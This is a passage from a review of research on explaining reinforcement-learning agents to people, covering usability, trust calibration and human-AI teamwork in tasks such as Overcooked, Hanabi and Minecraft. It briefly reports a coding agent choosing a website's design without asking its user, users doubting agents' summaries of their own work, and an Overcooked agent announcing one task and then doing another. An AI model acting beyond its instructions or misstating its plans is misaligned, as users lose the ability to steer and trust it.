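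People, however, rated the modified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. The questionnaire only partly supports Tambwekar and Gombolay's conclusion that people found text more usable. The tree and both texts scored higher than the program on ease of use, but the texts did not score significantly higher than the tree. People seem to have found the tree easy enough to use without recognising how much it helped them.

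Among participants with little computing experience, the comparison of prediction scores shifted towards the modified text and away from the tree and the program. Those with more experience had a weaker preference for text over the program. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. However, only 46 of the 231 participants reported any computing experience, and they rated their own experience.

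Seeing the car succeed improved people's attitude to the agent compared with seeing it crash. It had no significant effect on how useful or easy to use they found the agent, whether they intended to use it, or how well they predicted its behaviour. Both videos showed the same policy, so the difference in attitude came from which minute of driving people saw. The effect on trust is unclear. One test suggested that the first video mattered, but the trust ratings did not meet that test's assumptions.

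Tambwekar and Gombolay chose the policy in this study from 200 driving policies that people had specified, rather than training it with reinforcement learning. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2022), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues collected such policies by asking online workers to fill in a small tree from a fixed list of conditions and actions, then describe it in their own words. The same paper shows how reinforcement learning can start from a tree like this and improve it, and how to convert the result back into a tree that people can read. The four formats could therefore describe a learned policy, but only if it stays small. The tree in the experiment had three levels of questions. Many learned policies would need far more, and Retzlaff and colleagues point out that a text explanation that works on one page becomes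 unmanageable over many.

### Asking an agent why

*Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, a tool for questioning reinforcement learning agents through a chart of their possible actions. Users click on the action the agent chose to ask why it took it, and drag from there to another action to ask why it didn't take that one instead. They can also ask when the agent takes a given action. The answers appear as coloured lines that run through the conditions behind each action. The tool generates these answers from a decision tree fitted to the agent's behaviour, so they describe an approximation of the policy.

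Ten computer science students, none of them experts in reinforcement learning, compared these diagrams with text explanations of a simulated taxi. They rated the diagrams significantly higher for being easy to understand and process mentally, and for increasing their trust in the agent. All ten preferred the diagrams. They spent an average of 40 to 59 seconds on a diagram, depending on the type of question. The text explanations they finished took 56 to 98 seconds, but several participants gave up on some of them, so the averages are hard to compare.

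Participants ended each trial when they thought they had understood the explanation, and nobody checked whether they had. The study therefore measures satisfaction well but barely measures effectiveness. The text was also a weak point of comparison because it listed every condition in long sentences. Tambwekar and Gombolay's modified text suggests that better wording can make text much more appealing.

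The students also explored a robot that could carry two boxes but always delivered one before picking up another. All ten found that the tool helped them understand this behaviour. When a user asks why the robot didn't pick up the second box, the tool shows that the robot picks up a box only when it is carrying nothing. That is enough to predict what the robot will do, but it doesn't explain why training produced such inefficient behaviour.

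Three HIV researchers then examined an agent that recommended drug combinations. They found the tool easy to use, but someone who knew it well operated it for them, so their opinions can't show how they would manage alone. One researcher noticed a cluster of similar patients who received the same drugs, and took it as a sign that the agent had learned to treat similar patients consistently. This may be true, but a consistent agent can still recommend the wrong drugs.

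### Steering a coding agent

Coding agents are harder to supervise than a simulated taxi because a single run can include many actions. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of such agents for *From Watching to Steering*. When an agent went wrong, users could either let it continue and risk spreading the error, or restart it and lose the work that was sound. They also doubted the agents' summaries and wanted to see what the agents had done.

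Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, which draws an agent's run as a branching diagram. A user can open any step, return to an earlier one and start a new branch from there with a correction. In one case, an agent building a meal-planning website chose a visual style without asking. The user returned to the step just before the agent started building and told it to settle the design with him first, keeping the earlier discussion about what the website should do.

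To test how well people could read the diagrams, Yan and colleagues gave 20 people ten multiple-choice questions about recorded runs, such as where an error had occurred. Each person saw half the runs as diagrams and half as ordinary logs. They answered 95% correctly with the diagrams and 76% with the logs, and took an average of 44 seconds with the diagrams and 100 with the logs. This is better evidence of usability than ratings alone because it covers both effectiveness and efficiency. However, the study tested only whether people could read a finished run, not whether they could stop a live one in time.

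Eight experienced users then completed two tasks with the full tool and gave it an average of 85.9 on the System Usability Scale. The score was 89.4 on the eight general statements and 71.9 on the two about learning. Several users said that installing the tool was the main obstacle. The users had watched an eight-minute demonstration and had help with the installation. They did not rate any other tool, so the study can't show how highly they would have rated a good ordinary interface. The study did not examine how reinforcement learning had shaped the agents' behaviour.

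### Can a pleasant interface cause overtrust?

A better interface can raise trust even when the agent stays the same. Students in Mishra and colleagues' study reported that the diagrams increased their trust in the taxi more than the text did, although its policy was equally reliable in both formats. As with other cues, this increase could create overtrust or correct undertrust. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that saliency maps in particular can mislead people and create false trust.

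By contrast, Tambwekar and Gombolay found that people thought the modified text was more useful than the tree, but the format had no significant effect on their trust in the agent. This is some evidence that people can like an explanation without trusting the agent more, but it is not strong, because participants spent only about 18 minutes on the survey and had nothing to lose if the car crashed. The researchers suggest that people may not have felt the consequences enough for the explanation to affect their trust.

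Overtrust could also raise scores on usability questionnaires. One of the ten statements on the System Usability Scale concerns how confident the person felt. An owner who wrongly believes that her robot never drops anything will probably feel more confident than one who knows it breaks one cup in ten, and will give it a higher score.

Under ISO's definition, however, an interface that makes people overlook failures is less usable for supervision, because they achieve less of what they set out to do. ISO also lists reducing the risk of errors in use as a concern of usability. The danger comes mainly from measuring satisfaction and calling it usability. Making interfaces less pleasant would not help. The students who gave up on the text explanations learned little from them, and a supervisor who finds a log too unpleasant to read will miss the errors in it.

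To test for overtrust directly, researchers could pair a plain and a polished interface with a reliable and an unreliable agent, and record how often people rely on each. Suppose the results were:

| | Plain interface | Polished interface |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right 90% of the time | 70% | 85% |
| Agent right 60% of the time | 50% | 75% |

The polished interface raises reliance on both agents, but more for the worse one, so the gap in reliance shrinks from 20 percentage points to 10. If the interface had helped people notice failures, the gap would have grown.

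## Whether trust, understandability and usability improve teamwork

A person can trust an agent, predict its moves and find it easy to use, yet the two may still work badly together. Researchers have tested this by having people cook, play cards, build a house or search a town with an artificial partner. Some partners used reinforcement learning, while others followed hand-written rules or planned from a fixed model.

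### What counts as good teamwork

The most obvious measure is the joint result, such as the team's score or the time it takes. Suppose the cup robot and its owner have 40 cups to clear after a party:

| Who does the work | Time taken | Owner's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Owner alone | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Robot alone | 40 minutes | None |
| Both carry cups | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Robot carries, owner checks on it | 40 minutes | 5 minutes |

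When both carry cups, the team finishes sooner than the owner, its better member, would alone. If they never got in each other's way, they would finish in just over 13 minutes. When the owner only checks on the robot, the job takes twice as long as it would if she worked alone, but she does 15 minutes less work. A study that reported only the time taken would not show this benefit.

Gyevnar and Towers suggest also counting conflicts, such as when partners block each other or try to do the same job. This could show where the team lost its three minutes, though they admit that conflicts are hard to measure.

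Fluency is how smoothly partners work together, or, in roboticist Guy Hoffman's words, the "coordinated meshing of joint activities between members of a well-synchronized team". Researchers can measure it by timing how long each partner waits for the other, or with Hoffman's questionnaire, which has separate parts on fluency, trust, the robot's contribution and the bond between partners. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) adds scales, based on data from 409 people, for how cooperative a partner seems and how much the pair feels like a team.

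Cooperative card games need more than one player, so the natural comparison is with two people playing together. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on one website average 17 out of a possible 25 in Hanabi.

### From understanding to better results

The usual argument for explaining an agent to its partner has four steps:

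1. An explanation helps the person understand the agent.
2. Someone who understands the agent trusts it about as much as it deserves.
3. With calibrated trust, she relies on it when it will do well and steps in when it won't.
4. Better reliance improves the joint result.

*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) provides the strongest support. In the study, 140 online participants searched a simulated town on three missions of eight buildings each. A robot scanned each building and declared it safe or dangerous, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the participant then had to search the whole town again. The robot planned with a fixed POMDP and did not learn. One version was always right, and another had a faulty camera that sometimes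 missed gunmen.

The robot gave its verdict alone, with a confidence figure, or with a report of what each sensor had detected. A program generated these explanations from the robot's POMDP. With the faulty robot, the averages were:

| Robot's message | Trust (1–7) | Felt understanding (1–7) | Advice followed | Correct decisions | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 4.31 | 3.66 | 74% | 72% | 52% |
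| With confidence | 6.15 | 5.51 | 85% | 92% | 97% |
| With sensor reports | 6.07 | 5.71 | 82% | 87% | 94% |

Both explanations significantly improved every measure except the share of advice that people followed. However, which advice they followed changed a lot. The faulty robot gave wrong advice about 17% of the time. Together with the averages in the table, this implies that people who heard only the verdict followed roughly 78% of its correct advice and 57% of its wrong advice. With the confidence figure, they followed about 96% of the correct advice and 28% of the wrong advice. They also made the correct decision more than 83% of the time, which is the rate they would have reached by always following the robot's advice.

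The evidence for the steps about understanding and trust is weaker. People trusted the faulty robot that gave explanations almost as much as the perfect one, whose trust ratings averaged between 6.2 and 6.6. Wang, Pynadath and Hill suggest that a robot that reports its uncertainty is more useful than an equally faulty one that does not, so it may deserve more trust. But they measured understanding only by asking people whether they understood. Those who saw a confidence figure felt they understood how the robot made decisions, although a percentage does not explain this.

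People can also learn an agent's habits without any explanation. In *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat (2021) had people shoot down missiles in a video game with help from programmed aiming agents. Some agents missed consistently in one direction, while others with the same overall accuracy missed at random. When accuracy was high, people spent less time correcting the consistent agents and hit more missiles with them. This supports the later steps of the argument, since people can allow for an error they expect.

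### Partners that train with copies of themselves

In many shared tasks, the person has no advice to accept or reject and mainly needs to know where her partner is going so that she can do something else. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) introduced Overcooked-AI, a standard test of this kind of coordination based on a popular cooking game. Two cooks carry ingredients to a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both receive the same reward. They can't walk through each other, and if both try to enter the same tile, neither moves.

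An agent can learn the game through self-play, training with a copy of itself as its partner. Carroll and colleagues found that such agents played very well with their copies. They did significantly worse with a model of human play than agents trained to work with that model. The same pattern appeared, though less strongly, when the agents played with real people.

Suppose, for example, that the cooks can walk round a central counter in either direction. Two copies of an agent that has learned to go clockwise never collide, and they serve 10 soups. With a partner who goes anticlockwise, the agent serves only 2. If half of all people prefer each direction, it averages 6. An agent that waited to see which way its partner went might serve one soup fewer than the matched pair, but it would serve 9 with everyone. The agent won't learn to wait through self-play, because its copy always goes clockwise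 and waiting would only mean serving one soup fewer.

In Hanabi, copies can also develop private codes. Players build five coloured piles of cards, each from 1 to 5, and can see their partner's cards but not their own. They help each other with a limited number of hints, each of which points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Two copies might learn that a hint about colour means "discard your fifth card", which a human partner would have no reason to guess. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, collected scores from earlier work, including these:

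| Agent | With a copy | With unfamiliar agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD (learned) | 24.0 | 3.0 | Not reported |
| SAD with an extra training task | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play (learned) | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
| Intentional AI (rule-based) | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The test conditions varied, so small differences may mean little, but an agent's score with a copy of itself is clearly a poor guide to its score with people. Other-Play does better with people than the other learned agents because its training discourages private codes. For example, the training shuffles the colours so that the partners can't attach a secret meaning to one of them.

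Another remedy is to train an agent with many different partners. Fictitious co-play, for example, uses a pool of partners at different skill levels, but the pool may still lack partners with a particular person's preferences. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a cook who wants to make tomato soup. Her partner, an agent trained by fictitious co-play, ignores this and adds onions, which makes the soup worthless.

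Learned agents can score well compared with an expert human partner. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played Overcooked with four agents in a ring-shaped kitchen. People paired with an expert human averaged 3.25 points, and only CoMeDi, an agent exposed to a range of conventions in training, scored higher (p = 0.045). With four agents tested and a p-value so close to 0.05, the result needs repeating.

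### Good scores with an unpopular partner

Siu and colleagues had 29 adults play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a rule-based agent, without telling them which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and considered it the better player. Among their ratings, only mental workload did not clearly favour either agent, partly because some people had stopped trying to cooperate with Other-Play. One participant said "I don't know what the point is" after Other-Play had ignored several hints.

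Three participants gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference even though they scored higher with Other-Play. Each reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot.

The 19 people who rated themselves as experienced players judged Other-Play much more harshly than the 10 novices did, but the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts decide quickly by recognising familiar situations, which they can't do with a partner whose moves make no sense to them.

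The agents may not have been equally good partners, even though the difference in scores was not significant. One person's totals with the two agents differed by 57 points, and with so much variation, a study of 29 people could easily miss a modest average difference. Still, low trust and poor understanding did not obviously lower the teams' scores. Participants had agreed to finish all six games, whereas someone playing at home could choose another partner. Trust may therefore matter more to whether a team stays together than to how well it performs.

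*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger Hanabi experiment that first measured how AI agents play without people, then collected the opinions of 241 people who played with them. Here too, the team's final score was a poor guide to people's preferences. Measures such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it teamed with other AI agents predicted those preferences better.

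Neither comparison can show how a learned agent compares with a human partner. One of the studies in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* was designed to make that comparison possible. Its 94 participants played two games of Hanabi with another person, two with a rule-based agent and two with a learned agent that had trained with the rule-based one.

### Explanations while people work

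If people dislike a partner because they can't follow its moves, an explanation during the task might help, but reading it takes attention away from the task. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) measured both effects in the building game Minecraft. A person and an agent had to build a house from 89 objects as quickly as possible. The agent gathered and crafted materials, but only the person could build. The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand rather than training it, using a set of small decision trees to stand in for readable policies that a machine might learn.

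The agent gave either no explanation, a short line about its current choice, or a decision tree with the active branch highlighted. In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play and answered questions whenever it paused. Both explanations helped them understand how the agent chose its actions, but only the tree helped them predict what it would do next.

In the second experiment, 30 people who had each played Minecraft for at least 20 hours built the house alone, then with each version of the agent. Based on the solo times, the researchers called the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices. Novices finished significantly sooner with the status line than with either the tree or no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without them. They were also slower when the display included the agent's guess about what they were doing than when it showed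 only the agent's own policy.

Participants still rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the agent without explanations. The tree improved understanding and opinions the most, but it did not speed up either group. The groups were small, and the researchers defined them only after seeing the solo times, so the size of the effects is uncertain. Even so, the results show that better understanding does not always improve performance.

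A picture may demand less attention than a tree. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, tested pictures with two kinds of learned Overcooked agent, one trained by self-play and one by fictitious co-play. They built the display in three steps:

1. Record the agent's games with a copy of itself and with partners at three levels of skill.
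2. Train a separate neural network to predict the agent's next few moves from the game so far.
3. Draw the predicted moves on the kitchen floor as arrows and icons that change in size and fade with distance into the future.

Teams performed better with the arrows, and people better understood what was happening. The method only needs recordings of the agent's behaviour, so it would also work for a policy that nobody can interpret. It doesn't show why the agent is heading for the pot, but people may only need to know its route to keep out of its way.

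### An agent that announces its next task

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) used a learned Overcooked agent that could report its choices. A "manager" policy, trained by self-play, picks one of 12 tasks, such as fetching an onion, and a "worker" policy carries it out. Because the manager picks a task at every time step, the agent can announce the choice, for example with "Now I'll" followed by the name of the task.

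In pilot tests, constant announcements overwhelmed people. The final system therefore made announcements only when the person was in the way, when a task was essential to finishing a soup, when the agent had walked a certain distance or when it changed tasks. It also waited at least six seconds between announcements.

The 38 participants each played four 80-second games. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw explanations as text at the bottom of the screen and 10 heard them from a synthetic voice.

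| | No explanations | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Average gain per game | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Bond with the agent (1–7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Neither the scores (p = 0.136 for explanations against none) nor the gains (p = 0.087) differed significantly. Workload did not differ significantly between text and speech either. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster. However, straight lines through these averages rise from about 100 points in the first game to 128 in the last for the groups with explanations, compared with 118 to 132 for the group without. The groups with explanations could therefore have improved faster because they were recovering from an early distraction.

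The weaker bond is the study's clearest result (p = 0.003), and it remained significant after a correction for testing 13 ratings. The difference between text and no explanation was not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha argue that a voice makes the agent seem like a partner who does what it says. But nothing in the manager's design committed it to a plan, and it could change its plan a moment after announcing it. A participant who read the text noticed the same problem, reporting that the agent said it "was going to do A and then did B or C". By contrast, a participant who played with the silent agent wrote, "I think we became friends."

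Other explanations are possible. The voice depended on each participant's browser, and an unpleasant voice could have lowered the ratings. Some people who received text didn't notice it until the later games, so the text may have left the bond unharmed only because they missed the broken promises.

### What 38 people can rule out

Explanations had no statistically significant effect on the score. The 95% confidence interval for their effect, calculated from the reported averages and spreads, runs from a loss of about 25 points to a gain of about 4. This is fairly good evidence against a large average benefit for players like these, but it doesn't rule out a substantial loss, a small gain or no effect.

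Fernandes and Sardinha calculate that their sample had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.86 standard deviations, which is about 18 points. The difference they observed was 0.51 standard deviations. They would have needed about 60 people in each of two groups to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size.

The comparison between text and speech is even less certain. Speech scored 3 points higher, but the interval runs from roughly 17 points lower to 23 points higher, so designers can't conclude that the two work equally well. The participants were mostly experienced gamers, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average, so the results may not apply to beginners.

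### Changing the behaviour as well as explaining it

If an agent keeps changing its mind, an accurate explanation will only make this more obvious. One alternative is to make its behaviour easier to follow in the first place. Angelopoulos, Mangiacapra and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Transparency of Reinforcement Learning using Shielding for Human Preferences and Explanations*, tried this with a robot that used Q-learning to cross a grid. Participants placed the obstacles and the goal, and stated a preference, such as passing obstacles clockwise. A program called a shield then checked each action the robot chose:

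1. If the action was unsafe, the shield replaced it with a random safe one.
2. If the person's preferred action was safe and had at least as high a value estimate, the shield used that instead.
3. When the shield changed an action, the robot could explain the choice by comparing the two.

The preferred action can replace the action with the highest estimate only if their estimates are equal. The shield therefore mostly affects exploration, when the robot would otherwise take actions that look pointless to an observer.

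Each of the 26 participants saw the robot learn with preferences, with explanations, with both and with neither. They rated how well they understood its movements, how well they could tell what it would do next and how closely its behaviour matched their expectations. The combination scored significantly higher than explanations alone or neither on all three ratings. Preferences alone made the robot's movements easier to understand than explanations alone did. Explanations alone did not score significantly higher than neither.

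This suggests that explanations work better when the behaviour already makes sense to people. But the participants didn't work with the robot on a joint task, so the study can't show whether clearer learning leads to better teamwork. They may also have found the robot predictable simply because it took the route they had asked for.

### Why the results differ

An explanation is worthwhile during joint work if the decisions it improves are worth more than the attention it takes:

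net benefit = p × g − c

Let p be the chance that the explanation improves the person's next decision, g the gain when it does, and c the time it takes to read. Suppose that in a game like Minecraft, someone who misunderstands her partner wastes 30 seconds fetching wood the partner has already collected, and that a status line takes 1 second to read and a decision tree takes 4.

| | Chance of preventing the mistake | Status line | Decision tree |
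|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | Saves 2 seconds | Loses 1 second |
| Expert | 2% | Loses 0.4 seconds | Loses 3.4 seconds |

These invented numbers reproduce the main pattern in the Minecraft results. An expert can already predict fairly well what a cooperative partner will do, so an explanation mostly takes up her time. Experts may still need explanations sometimes. The Hanabi experts struggled to understand Other-Play, and a good explanation of its hints might have helped them more than it would have helped novices, but the study didn't test one.

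Time pressure makes explanations harder to read. People searching the simulated town could read the robot's message before they entered a building, and a few seconds of reading could save them from starting again. Overcooked players have to keep moving while they read. The arrows in the study by Wang, Chen and colleagues appeared on the part of the screen where players were already looking, whereas the text in the study by Fernandes and Sardinha appeared below it. One participant who noticed the text only in his last game said that he had been watching the middle of the screen. This is a usability problem, because players can't use an explanation they don't see, even if it is clear.

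The content of an explanation matters too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a large study of human-agent teams, found counterfactual explanations more helpful than confidence scores. Confidence scores helped in the simulated town, where a low score was a good reason to put on protective gear. In Overcooked, a player told that her partner was 70% sure about fetching an onion would still not know which way to walk. The arrows showed several moves ahead, while the spoken messages covered only the current task, which the agent might abandon.

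Finally, people need to be able to act on what they learn. In the town, they could reject the robot's verdict by putting on gear. In the study by Fernandes and Sardinha, one participant complained that he could hear the agent's intentions but couldn't tell it to do something else. When the town robot was always right, there was no bad advice to catch, and people made the correct decision 93% of the time without explanations and 88% with a confidence figure. The difference was not significant, but a robot that is always right but reports doubt could easily lead its partner to reject good advice.
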